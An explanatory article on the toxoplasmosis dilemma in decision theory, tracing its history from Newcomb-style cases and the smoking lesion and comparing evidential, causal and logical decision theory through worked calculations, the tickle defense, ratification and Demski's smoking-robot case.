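# The toxoplasmosis dilemma in decision theory

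## What the toxoplasmosis dilemma asks and where it came from

The toxoplasmosis dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. In it, a person would enjoy petting a kitten, but doing so would be a bad sign, although it could do no harm. Philosophers call this a Newcomblike problem, a decision in which your choice is correlated with something it does not cause. The term comes from Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about a predictor and two boxes of money.

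The usual statement of the dilemma comes from *Toxoplasmosis dilemma*, an encyclopedia-style page that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the website Arbital and last revised in August 2016. Toxoplasmosis is infection with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite whose main hosts are cats. In Yudkowsky's imagined experiment, researchers pay each subject $10, explain that toxoplasmosis exists, and bring in a cute kitten that has tested free of the parasite. The subject may pet the kitten for five minutes or go straight home. Latent (non-acute) toxoplasmosis turns out to be present in 20% of those who pet the kitten and 10% of those who decline.

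Now you are a subject in a similar experiment. Petting the kitten is worth 1,000 units of pleasure to you, and having the parasite means a loss of 10,000,000. You can't catch it from this kitten, so you either have it already or you don't. Do you pet the kitten? The percentages and units are invented, and Yudkowsky chose the amounts to resemble those in Newcomb's problem, which offers a certain thousand dollars and a possible million. Here, a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of having the parasite changes the expected loss by a million units.

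In the archived copy, his text, Arbital's *Toxoplasmosis dilemma*, has only a reminder to insert a causal diagram. The diagram would have the parasite at the top, with one arrow from the parasite to fondness for cats and another from fondness to petting. A separate arrow would run from the parasite to illness. There would be no arrow from petting to the parasite, because this kitten does not carry it, and none from petting to illness. The parasite is a common cause, a single factor that produces two things and so makes them correlated.

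Some invented head counts show how little the parasite has to do. Suppose 1,000 people take part and half of them pet the kitten. Then 100 of the 500 petters have the parasite, and so do 50 of the 500 who went home. Sort the same people by infection instead, and two thirds of the 150 infected subjects petted the kitten, against 47% of the 850 healthy ones. A moderate push towards cats is enough to double the infection rate among petters. In this example the base rate, meaning the share of all subjects who are infected whatever they choose, is 15%. An observer who knows only that and then sees you reach for the kitten should raise the estimate for you to 20%. If an experimenter seized your hand and pressed it onto the kitten, the observer would learn nothing about you and should stay at 15%. (Yudkowsky does not give the share of subjects who pet, so his base rate could lie anywhere between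 10% and 20%.)

The debate over the case involves three rival theories of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best causal effects. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories under which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Its best-known member is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*.

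An agent who follows EDT in its plain form goes home without petting the kitten, because petting it would be evidence of bad health. An agent who follows CDT pets the kitten, because the only effect is five pleasant minutes. An LDT agent also pets it, because a different output from its decision procedure would not change whether it has the parasite. Some defenders of EDT deny that the theory recommends going home. They argue that the urge to pet the kitten already provides the evidence of bad health, and that acting on the urge adds none. This argument is called the tickle defense.

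Most people who encounter the case think you should pet the kitten, which made earlier versions of it useful as arguments against EDT. Yudkowsky says those versions played a large part in the invention of CDT and its wide adoption over EDT. More recent interest in the case centers on LDT, which agrees with CDT about petting the kitten and with EDT about taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. Many philosophers regard the two problems as the same, so LDT's supporters have to explain how they differ.

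### From Solomon to the kitten

The dilemma's structure is almost fifty years older than the version with the kitten. Robert Nozick's 1969 paper, which introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers, already contained an unnamed case of this kind, as Yudkowsky (2010) notes in *Timeless Decision Theory*. The name came from a story about King Solomon that Allan Gibbard and William Harper told in 1978. Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that rulers are either charismatic or uncharismatic, and that uncharismatic rulers often face revolts. He also knows that uncharismatic rulers often send for other men's wives, while charismatic ones rarely do. The revolts result from a sneaky and ignoble bearing, not from the affairs. Sending for the woman would therefore be evidence that Solomon is uncharismatic and will face a revolt, but it would not help cause one.

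A medical version, the smoking lesion problem, followed and became the textbook case. Yudkowsky and Soares trace it to Brian Skyrms in 1980. In this problem, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself does not cause the cancer. In their version, 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it develop the cancer. The agent values smoking at the equivalent of $1,000 and escaping death from cancer at $1,000,000. Other versions replace the lesion with a gene. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a 2021 blog post on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, uses the gene version and reports that almost everyone regards "don't smoke" as the wrong advice in that case.

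The smoking example is flawed because smoking does cause lung cancer, and readers have to ignore this well-known fact while consulting their intuitions about the smoker's choice. In 2010, Yudkowsky gave this as his reason for not using the example. He cited psychological research in which people given a syllogism about a familiar subject often pick the conclusion that common sense favors over the one that follows logically. Someone who feels uneasy about the smoker's choice may be reacting to real cigarettes, in which case the example doesn't test EDT. Solomon's case has a milder form of the same flaw, since few people believe that a king can take his subjects' wives without affecting his subjects' loyalty.

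Yudkowsky's own substitute was chewing gum. A first study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. A second study finds a gene, CGTA, which most chewers have. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die and 99% of non-chewers; among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers. Gum protects everybody a little. Chewers die more often because the gene that makes people prone to abscesses also makes them chew. (The two sets of figures cannot describe one population, because no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, but the idea survives the arithmetic.)

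The smoker and the kitten-petter give up a pleasure if they abstain, but the person who abstains from gum gives up protection against the very disease that abstaining is supposed to be evidence against. This makes the evidential advice look worse than it does in the kitten case, but it also mixes the question of whether to avoid bad news with the question of whether to take medicine. The reader must also absorb two studies, a made-up gene and a table of death rates before there is anything to decide.

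The parasite first appeared in Alex Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023). The cited year is that of a preprint server copy, but the paper dates from 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Altair had been a research fellow, announced it on its blog on 19 April 2013 (MIRI, 2013). MIRI had posted the paper on its own website so that readers would not have to wait two years for a journal to publish it. Altair meant it as a short and more exact introduction to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (proposed in 2010), an early member of the LDT family. He needed one problem on which EDT fails and one on which CDT fails. He used the prisoner's dilemma for CDT and wrote the "toxoplasmosis problem" for EDT. He explained in a footnote that he wanted a real-life case that, unlike the smoking lesion, did not conflict with common knowledge.

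Altair's version has no kitten and no percentages. The parasite raises the chance of adoring cats and, separately, the chance of harmful symptoms. The agent gets a small benefit from adoring cats and suffers a much larger loss from the symptoms. The weak point is that the act under decision is "adoring cats", which is hardly something one decides to do. It is also what the parasite is supposed to produce, so an effect of the parasite and a choice share one node of the diagram. Yudkowsky's 2016 page, which renamed the "problem" a "dilemma", separates the state of being fond of cats from the act of petting them, which a fond subject can still decline to do. Because fondness now comes between the parasite and the act, a subject can notice it before choosing, and the tickle defense starts from this possibility.

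The toxoplasmosis dilemma has not replaced the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the older example in 2017, a year after the kitten page, and the 2021 post on Ahmed's book also uses it.

### The parasite outside the thought experiment

The part of the story about rodents has the most evidence behind it. According to Yudkowsky, infected rats are less averse to the smell of cats. A rat that doesn't avoid cats is more likely to be eaten by one, which returns the parasite to the host it needs. Altair adds that infected rats may even be attracted to cat urine. In people, the infection is common and usually causes no symptoms. *Distillations*, the magazine of the Science History Institute, gives an estimate that about a third of all humans are infected. Altair mentions correlations between toxoplasmosis and psychiatric disorders, and Yudkowsky names schizophrenia. These correlations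 don't establish whether the parasite causes the disorders, and the dilemma itself depends on the same distinction between correlation and causation.

The evidence that the parasite makes people fond of cats, which the dilemma assumes, is much weaker. Yudkowsky recalls that the idea spread from 2011, when newspapers wrote about "crazy cat lady syndrome". By 2016 he thought that the studies behind it might have failed to replicate, but he told his readers he would pretend otherwise because the example was too good to lose. Altair, writing between those dates, had described the attraction to cats in humans as speculated about but not tested, so the two disagree about whether there was a finding to replicate. *Distillations* mentions a later study that found the link between the parasite's cysts and behavior "tenuous at best". None of this is evidence that people who pet kittens are twice as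 likely to be infected, so the 20% and 10% figures are best treated purely as stipulations.

Altair argued that, whether or not the medical ideas are correct, they now deserve some probability above zero, and an agent who believes in the diagram has a decision to make. This is part of a wider dispute about whether realistic Newcomblike problems exist at all. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes how the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life cases others had proposed and argued that none qualified. According to the 2021 post, Ahmed admits only versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The post argues that it doesn't matter how easily such cases arise, provided that we can clearly understand what one would involve. That seems right for the kitten example, which has to be easy to believe only while the reader thinks about it. It is easier to believe than the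 smoking lesion, since few readers hold firm views on what *Toxoplasma* does to human affections.

Many of them do know, however, that people can catch toxoplasmosis from cats. The US CDC's *Toxoplasmosis*, a page of advice for cat owners, warns against adopting stray cats, especially kittens, because younger cats are more likely to shed the parasite in their feces. The risk is modest. UCLA Health's *Toxoplasmosis a small risk in owning a cat* explains that a person has to swallow feces from an infected cat during the roughly ten days when it is shedding the parasite, and that pork, lamb, venison and shellfish are more common sources. But cats can still cause infection, and Altair's version doesn't rule this out. Someone who starts adoring cats will probably end up living with one and cleaning its litter box. Adoring cats would then raise the chance of infection, which gives a follower of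 CDT a causal reason to hesitate.

Yudkowsky's kitten has been tested, so petting it cannot infect anyone, but the subjects may have caught the parasite from other cats earlier in their lives. Perhaps the petters in the experiment are infected more often because people who like cats have spent years around them, and the parasite has no influence on anyone's tastes. The diagram would then need to be redrawn with fondness for cats at the top, one arrow running from it to petting and another running through years of cat ownership to infection. Someone deciding whether to pet the kitten would still face the same problem, because petting it would be a sign of infection without causing it.

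## What evidential and causal decision theory advise

EDT and CDT are both theories of expected utility. To evaluate an act, you list its possible outcomes, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. You then choose the act with the highest total. The two theories differ only in which probability you use. For an act a, with U(o) as the value of an outcome o, the formulas are:

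EDT: value of a = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: value of a = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

P(o | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, the chance of the outcome among cases where the act occurs. Here, you would estimate it by finding the fraction of people who petted the kitten that have the parasite. The do-operator in the second formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for setting the act from outside. You erase every arrow into the act in the causal diagram, fix the act at the value you are considering, and recalculate only what the act affects. This matches the earlier case of the experimenter who presses your hand onto the kitten, where petting is no evidence of infection.

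People use both kinds of supposition in ordinary thought. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, illustrates them with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If you add this hypothesis to what you know, including that Hitler never used such weapons, you infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If you instead ask what would have happened had the weapons program succeeded, you conclude that he would probably have used them. An EDT agent evaluates acts by the first kind of supposition and a CDT agent by the second.

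The kitten dilemma has four possible outcomes:

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −9,999,000 | 1,000 |
| Go home | −10,000,000 | 0 |

An EDT agent uses 20% as the chance of infection for petting and 10% for going home. Petting is worth 1,000 − 0.20 × 10,000,000 = −1,999,000, and going home is worth −0.10 × 10,000,000 = −1,000,000. Going home is better by 999,000 units.

A CDT agent uses the same probability of infection, p, for both acts, because petting has no effect on whether the agent is infected. Petting is worth 1,000 − 10,000,000p and going home is worth −10,000,000p. Petting is worth 1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent can choose it without knowing p. If half the subjects pet, the base rate of infection is 15%, which makes petting worth −1,499,000 and going home −1,500,000.

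If the kitten did carry the parasite, and petting it raised the risk of infection from 10% to 20%, the CDT agent would go home, because petting it would now do harm. The EDT agent's calculation would not change. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the same point about a smoker who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Under EDT, it should not matter to this smoker whether cigarettes cause cancer or only indicate it. The chapter then raises the question of why anyone who cares about whether they have cancer, not whether they know it, would give up a pleasure to suppress the evidence.

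### Altair's condition

How much would petting have to be worth before an EDT agent did it? Altair worked this out in general terms. Let s be the small benefit of the act and B the big loss from illness. (His act was adoring cats; petting can stand in for it.) The EDT value of petting is s − P(ill | pet) × B, and the value of declining is −P(ill | decline) × B. Petting comes out ahead when

s − P(ill | pet) × B > −P(ill | decline) × B

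and, after moving the illness terms to one side and dividing by B, when

s/B > P(ill | pet) − P(ill | decline).

With Yudkowsky's numbers, and with infection replacing illness, the left side is 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0001 and the right side is 0.10, so the condition fails by a factor of a thousand. An EDT agent would pet the kitten only if five minutes with it were worth more than a million units, or if the infection rates of people who pet it and people who decline differed by less than 0.01 percentage points.

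Altair adds that what matters about the inequality is "that there is a condition at all". The same algebra for CDT gives s/B > P(ill | do(pet)) − P(ill | do(decline)). The right side is zero because petting does not affect your health, so any pleasure at all is enough reason to pet the kitten. An EDT agent's decision depends on how closely petting and infection are correlated in other people. If the researchers found an error in their records and reduced the gap from ten percentage points to 0.005, the agent would go back and pet the kitten, although neither the kitten nor the agent's health had changed.

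David Lewis made a broader version of this complaint in 1981. He charged that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but not with his use of Newcomb's problem to support it, since followers of some other theories, including FDT, also take one box. The kitten case supports the charge better, because an FDT agent pets the kitten.

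Evidentialists answer that if an act is more likely under one hidden state than under another, performing it should inform you about the hidden state, whether or not there is a causal connection (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*). An observer who sees a subject pet the kitten should raise their estimate of the probability that the subject is infected, and it would be odd for the subject not to do the same.

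This answer is right about belief, but a CDT agent can accept all of it. A CDT agent who has petted the kitten may also conclude that infection is now 20% likely. The dispute is over whether that later belief counts against petting, and Bayes' rule doesn't settle it. EDT is simpler here because it requires only conditional probabilities, which everyone understands fairly well, while CDT also requires knowing what causes what.

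### Whose infection rates?

The 20% and 10% figures describe a group of experimental subjects and may not apply to you. Neal distinguishes the probabilities of an outside observer, who has only the frequencies from past cases, from those of the person deciding, who knows much more. An EDT agent should use the decider's probabilities. These match the observer's only if, given your act, nothing else you know is relevant to whether you are infected. Neal compares this with a distinction Ellery Eells drew in 1981 between beliefs about a randomly selected participant and beliefs about the particular person choosing.

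Ordinary private knowledge does little to change EDT's advice. A subject who has never lived with a cat and eats no meat may reasonably think both percentages are too high for her, but the advice depends on the gap between them, and that gap can shrink a lot before the advice changes. If she is 99% sure that petting and infection are unrelated in people like her, and gives the remaining 1% to the published gap of ten points, her expected gap is a tenth of a percentage point. This is still ten times the gap below which EDT would advise petting.

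Knowing which decision theory you follow is a stronger reason to doubt that the correlation applies to you. If every subject followed EDT, all of them would go home, infected or not, and there would be no correlation. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows this for the smoking lesion with a formal causal model in which the theory and beliefs of an EDT or CDT agent completely determine what the agent does. If the lesion affects neither of these, it can influence smoking only in people who follow some other rule. The kitten figures must likewise come from subjects who petted the kitten because they felt like it.

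Yudkowsky considered this objection in his 2016 statement of the dilemma and thought that a careful EDT agent would still go home. Such an agent realizes that all EDT agents decline to pet the kitten, so its own declining is no longer especially good news. It should expect to be infected at the base rate, not at the 10% rate found among ordinary decliners. If half of ordinary subjects pet the kitten, the base rate is 15% and going home is worth −1,500,000. But learning that it had petted the kitten would still be bad news for the agent, because its probability of infection would then be 20%. Petting is therefore worth −1,999,000, which is 499,000 less than going home.

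The reply does not depend much on the assumption that half of the subjects pet. If a share f of them do, the base rate is 10% plus f times ten points, and going home is worth −1,000,000 × (1 + f). This is better than the −1,999,000 for petting unless f is above 0.999. The reply depends far more on the 20% infection rate, which comes from people who pet kittens on a whim. The agent is applying that rate to an imagined EDT agent who has done the arithmetic, concluded that it should go home, and petted the kitten anyway. If no such agent ever pets, P(infected | pet) is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring an agent's model of the world to give every action a nonzero probability.

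So the agent has to consider why it might lapse. If an overwhelming fondness for the kitten would override its calculations, infected agents would lapse more often, and 20% might even be too low. If its hand would slip at random, a lapse would not be evidence of infection. Infection would then be 15% likely after either act, and the EDT agent would pet the kitten for the extra 1,000 units. The dilemma doesn't specify which explanation is right, though the first seems closer to why people give in to the urge to pet kittens.

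Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which a very unlikely event changes what an EDT agent chooses. She can take either $1 or $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would have done. If that happens, she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, she will see taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her. She therefore expects a net loss of $900 from taking the $100, so she takes the $1, which keeps her belief about herself true.

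They object that the smoking lesion problem gives the EDT agent, whom they name Eve, false beliefs about her own population. If she lives among EDT agents, none of them smoke, and the correlation she worries about doesn't exist. Her beliefs would be accurate only if the people around her decided by some other procedure and she knew neither this nor her own desires. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

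Part of this complaint does not apply to the kitten dilemma, because its figures come from an earlier group of subjects who are not assumed to be EDT agents. It is less clear whether Eve must also be unaware that she differs from them. The 2017 complaint is in tension with Yudkowsky's own reply from the year before, in which the EDT agent knows that ordinary subjects decide differently and still goes home.

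Neal describes another way to keep the correlation, even among people who have thought hard about the problem. Suppose that everyone has the same desire to smoke and the same beliefs about smoking, but that the lesion makes people more likely to adopt a decision rule such as CDT. People with the lesion then smoke more often because they reason differently. A parasite that turned its hosts into causal decision theorists would preserve the correlation in the kitten case in the same way. Eells had ruled this out because he thought rational people all use the correct rule, whether or not the common cause is present. Neal replies that careful people have disagreed about decision rules for decades, so many of them must be mistaken. He admits that his story is implausible, but thinks it is not much less plausible than the usual one.

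Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could teach one decision theory to everybody. He proves that average utility would be at least as high under CDT as under EDT, provided that people's beliefs are correct and the theory affects their welfare only through their acts. In the kitten case, 15% of people are infected under either theory. Average utility is −1,499,000 under CDT and −1,500,000 under EDT, a difference of 1,000 units, which is the pleasure one kitten gives. An evidentialist could object that Sjölander's test is itself causal, since it compares what would happen if someone set the theory from outside, but the EDT agents in this population still seem to gain nothing in return for the lost utility.

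### A kitten and a doctor

Everitt and colleagues extended the problem from one decision to several. They started from a single-step version with smaller numbers. Half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers utility by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1. Infected agents pet with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Under EDT, the expected utility is −7 for petting and −2 for declining. Under CDT, it is −4 for petting and −5 for declining. EDT therefore again advises declining, and CDT advises petting.

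In the longer version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 units and removes the parasite. An agent who skips the doctor may then meet a kitten and, if so, must decide whether to pet it. Healthy agents always meet a kitten, but infected agents meet one only 20% of the time.

When an agent has two decisions to make, EDT splits into two theories. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan that way, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. CDT does not split this way, because setting future actions from outside provides no evidence about the present.

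If the action-evidential agent skips the doctor, it has a 40% chance of falling ill without seeing a kitten. In the other 60% of cases, it meets a kitten and declines to pet it, which lowers its chance of infection to 1 in 21. The expected utility of this plan is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. Seeing the doctor reduces utility by only 4, so the agent goes.

The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to refuse any kitten as evidence of good health from the start. In the calculation by Everitt and colleagues, this lowers the chance of falling ill before meeting a kitten from 40% to 10 in 31, about 32%. Skipping the doctor is then worth about −3.5, so the agent stays at home. They did not calculate the values for the causal agent, but their probabilities give −4.4 without the doctor, which combines a loss of 5 from the 50% chance of infection with a gain of 0.6 from the chance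 to pet a kitten.

| Agent | Value without the doctor | Value with the doctor | Sees the doctor? | Would pet a kitten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | −4 | Yes | No |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | −4 | No | No |
| Causal | −4.4 | −4 | Yes | Yes |

The −3.5 depends heavily on a technicality. Every agent in the model must act twice, so one that has already fallen ill still makes a yes-or-no choice that has no effect, and it is equally likely to give either answer. The policy-evidential agent conditions on answering "no" there too, which halves the weight of the branch in which it is ill. Without this extra choice, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and this agent, too, would pay for treatment. The intended result returns if the agent conditions directly on being the kind of agent that would refuse a kitten. In the model, only 20% of such agents are infected,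 so skipping the doctor is worth −2.

On that reading, the evidential mistake, if it is one, does more harm than in the original dilemma, because the agent goes without a cure rather than five minutes of pleasure. The question about populations also applies here. If all agents were policy-evidential, they would all plan to refuse kittens, and half would still be infected. By skipping the doctor, they would lose an average of 5 units each, compared with 4 if they were treated.

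## The tickle defense and its limits

The calculations so far treat petting as the first sign an agent gets of her own infection. Most people would notice an earlier sign, which is wanting to pet the kitten when they see it. The tickle defense uses this desire to argue that an EDT agent can pet the kitten. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with a version of Newcomb's problem in which you feel a tickle in your little finger whenever the million is in the box. Once you have felt it, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box.

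For the kitten, the argument needs two premises:

1. The parasite affects whether people pet the kitten only by making them fond of cats.
2. The agent notices how fond she is before she chooses.

If both are true, her fondness screens off petting from infection, meaning that once she knows about the urge, petting is no further evidence of infection. If her chance of infection given the urge is 20%, it stays at 20% whether she pets the kitten or goes home. Petting is then worth 1,000 − 2,000,000 = −1,999,000 and going home is worth −2,000,000, so she pets the kitten for the extra 1,000 units. Petting has the same value as in the plain EDT calculation, but going home is worth a million units less, because leaving is no longer evidence against infection once she knows she wanted to stay.

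Under Altair's condition, an EDT agent will pet the kitten only if she knows her own urge well enough that noticing it shrinks the ten-percentage-point gap in infection risk to less than 1 in 10,000.

An invented example shows how accurately the agent must know her own urges for the tickle defense to work. Half of all subjects have the urge to pet the kitten. Of these, 90% pet it, as do 10% of the others. To match Yudkowsky's figures, the infection rate must then be 21.25% among subjects with the urge and 8.75% among the rest. Our agent senses that she has the urge, and her sense of this is right 99% of the time. Going home would still be some evidence that she had misread herself. Her chance of having the urge is 99.9% if she pets the kitten and 91.7% if she leaves, so her infection risk differs by about one percentage point. That difference is a hundred times too large for her to choose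 petting, so she goes home. She would pet the kitten only if she misread herself less than about once in 11,000 times.

People usually know whether they want to pet a kitten. But if infection correlates with the strength of the urge, they also have to judge how strong it is, and it's hard to believe that anyone does this with an error of 1 in 11,000.

### Metatickles and ratification

Eells argued that a sophisticated agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires is a better guide than a felt urge. As Huttegger explains, Eells assumed that a common cause leads a rational person to an act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows those beliefs and desires, the act can't tell her anything more about the common cause. Eells called this self-knowledge a metatickle. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) quotes his condition for EDT to give correct advice,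 that the decision maker "monitors" the relevant parts of his own deliberation.

Some agents can't observe their desires directly. Yudkowsky explains that Eells let these agents use a tentative decision as evidence of what they desire. An agent who finds herself leaning towards petting learns that she is probably fond of cats, reconsiders, and repeats the process until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that the agent must assign probabilities to her own decisions and sometimes revise them sharply, and that the process may never end.

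The philosopher Richard Jeffrey reached a similar result with ratification, the requirement that a choice still look best to the agent once she takes into account that she has made it. She supposes that she has settled on an act, updates her estimate of the chance that she is infected, and compares the two acts using that same estimate for both.

| Supposed decision | Chance of infection | Value of petting | Value of going home | Ratified? |
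|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | 20% | −1,999,000 | −2,000,000 | Yes |
| Go home | 10% | −999,000 | −1,000,000 | No |

Having decided to go home, she would see that petting the kitten was worth 1,000 more, so only petting passes the test.

A CDT agent who adds ratification gets the same table, but she would have petted the kitten anyway. Ratification makes a difference to CDT in cases such as Death in Damascus, in which Death has correctly predicted which city the agent will be in tomorrow. If she expects to stay in Damascus, she wants to flee to Aleppo, and if she expects to flee, she wants to stay. Yudkowsky and Soares report that when survival is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000, one ratification procedure leaves her 50.05% likely to stay. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) extends Huttegger's work on metatickles to this case.

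An EDT agent who uses metatickles or ratification also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. When Eells was writing, most decision theorists considered this the rational choice, so this result counted in the defense's favor. Yudkowsky would prefer an agent that chews the protective gum and takes only one box, but he says that nobody has a formal rule for using the defense in one problem and not the other.

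Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would end where Eells and Jeffrey expected. In his model, an agent gradually becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has higher evidential value. The correlation between her acts and the hidden state fades as she nears certainty in either direction. Skyrms applied the model to Newcomb's problem, but it also applies to the kitten case. While the agent is undecided, the gap in infection risk between the two acts is wide, so she becomes more confident that she will go home. As her confidence rises, the gap shrinks. When it reaches 1 in 10,000, the acts are equally good and her confidence stops rising. She remains almost sure she will leave but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

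Huttegger's repair is to let the agent keep deliberating after the two acts tie. If reflection on her own attitudes keeps weakening the correlation, she will come to favor two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, or petting the cat in this one, wherever she started. But that condition already grants much of what the tickle defense is supposed to establish. Huttegger accepts that reflection may not uncover everything, and limits his result to agents who act with "integrity", meaning that only their beliefs, desires and decision rule determine what they choose.

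### Agents who don't know their own desires

David Lewis accepted that the defense works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also guide people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are before they act. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since its followers have to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and that we should compare the best version of each theory. In the kitten case, though, CDT is much less demanding than the tickle defense, because the agent needs to know only that petting doesn't cause infection, which the researchers have told her.

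Some evidentialists go further and suggest that nobody could apply decision theory without knowing their own desires. Wolfgang Schwarz calls this confused in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. Decision theory requires you to choose the act that is best given your beliefs and desires, and you might do so reliably while knowing nothing about them.

The premise that the parasite works only through fondness is also open to doubt. Bas van Fraassen suggested a smoking gene that also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. A parasite might likewise weaken people's self-control around kittens, so that acting on the urge would be evidence of infection beyond the urge itself. Arif Ahmed, who discusses medical Newcomb problems in a 2005 paper and a 2014 book, answers that the agent's real options in van Fraassen's case are trying to smoke and not trying. Trying is not evidence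 of the gene, so an EDT agent tries. Schwarz finds this convincing, and it seems right for the kitten case too. But it doesn't cover Neal's story, in which the common cause changes the agent's decision rule.

Ahmed also gives an argument that requires less self-knowledge. He assumes that EDT advises leaving, and that the agent knows both that petting is worse news than leaving and that, if she leaves, this will be her reason. By leaving, she learns that she acts on such reasons, which isn't evidence that she is healthy. So leaving isn't good news and petting isn't bad news, which contradicts what he assumed. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a similar argument that avoiding smoking is good news if you do it because you can't stand tobacco, but neutral news if you do it for fear of cancer.

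However, "neutral" has to mean exactly neutral. Suppose an agent thinks she has a 0.1% chance of petting the kitten, and that infection is 15% likely overall and 20% likely if she pets it. Infection is then 14.995% likely if she leaves. Leaving is almost neutral news, but petting still raises the probability of infection by five percentage points. Yudkowsky's careful EDT agent, who expects to go home and treats a lapse as a bad sign, is in this position.

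Schwarz offers a case in which Ahmed's agent would not know that smoking was bad news. A gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. You don't have the gene but don't know this. You would slightly like to smoke but would much prefer to avoid cancer. Since every carrier smokes, not smoking is excellent news, and EDT advises against smoking. Ahmed suggests that deliberating would reveal your desire to you. Schwarz replies that if you aren't yet certain you will smoke, smoking is still bad news, and if you are certain, the value of not smoking is undefined. He isn't fully convinced that his case is coherent, but it looks acceptable to him.

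Other defenders of EDT don't use the tickle defense. *Did EDT get it right all along?*, another LessWrong post, argues that refusing is the correct choice in medical Newcomb problems.

### Demski's smoking robots

Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, designed a case to block the defense. A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but no robot can inspect its own tastes. A robot uses its tastes to calculate the value of acts, but it can learn what those tastes are only from what it does.

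Each robot also smokes at random on rare occasions, which keeps the conditional probabilities defined. Smoke-lovers settle between smoking only on those occasions and smoking freely. If they smoked only at random, smoking would not be evidence of being on the list, so they would start choosing to smoke. If they smoked freely, smoking would be a near-certain sign of being on the list, so they would stop. A commenter on the post calculated that when smoke-lovers make up a share n of the population, with n below 90%, they smoke 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²) times as often as the random rate. For n = 0.5 this is 1.5. Then 60% of smoking robots are smoke-lovers, and a smoke-lover values smoking at 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, the same as abstaining.

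With a random rate of 1%, evidential smoke-lovers would smoke 1.5% of the time, while causal smoke-lovers always smoke. The hunter destroys both kinds of robot, so the evidential ones gain nothing by not smoking and give up 10 units almost every time.

Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, but he thinks it is a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. He was testing the idea that CDT might be right because it would agree with EDT for an ideal agent who could see every input to its own decision. Real agents can't, and on this view CDT corrects the resulting error by cutting the connections that those inputs would have screened off.

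Another commenter replied with different payoffs, under which CDT seems to lose. In this version, a smoke-lover enjoys smoking but falls terribly ill afterwards, unless the hunter comes first.

| Smoke-lover's values | Hunted | Not hunted |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's version: smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Demski's version: abstain | −100 | 0 |
| Reversed version: smoke | 10 | −90 |
| Reversed version: abstain | 0 | 0 |

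The other robots have no reason to smoke. A causal smoke-lover gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will come. It values smoking at about 10, smokes, and is right. The commenter blamed the set-up for both results, because a robot considers that it might not be a smoke-lover, yet uses a smoke-lover's tastes to calculate the value of smoking in that case.

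In defense of CDT, a third commenter retold the reversed case as a story about a magic sword that helps good people do heroic deeds and curses evil people with lifelong itching. If you can't tell which kind you are, and most people in the kingdom are evil, you should leave the sword alone. The case rules out the kind of introspection that would let you conclude you are good because you feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding the sword.

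Demski called the reversed case an excellent example and tried a compromise rule that scores each act by how much better it does than the alternative, given the beliefs the robot would have after choosing that act. Smoking scores 10 in both versions. But the second commenter showed that abstaining scores at least 40 in the reversed version, and Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

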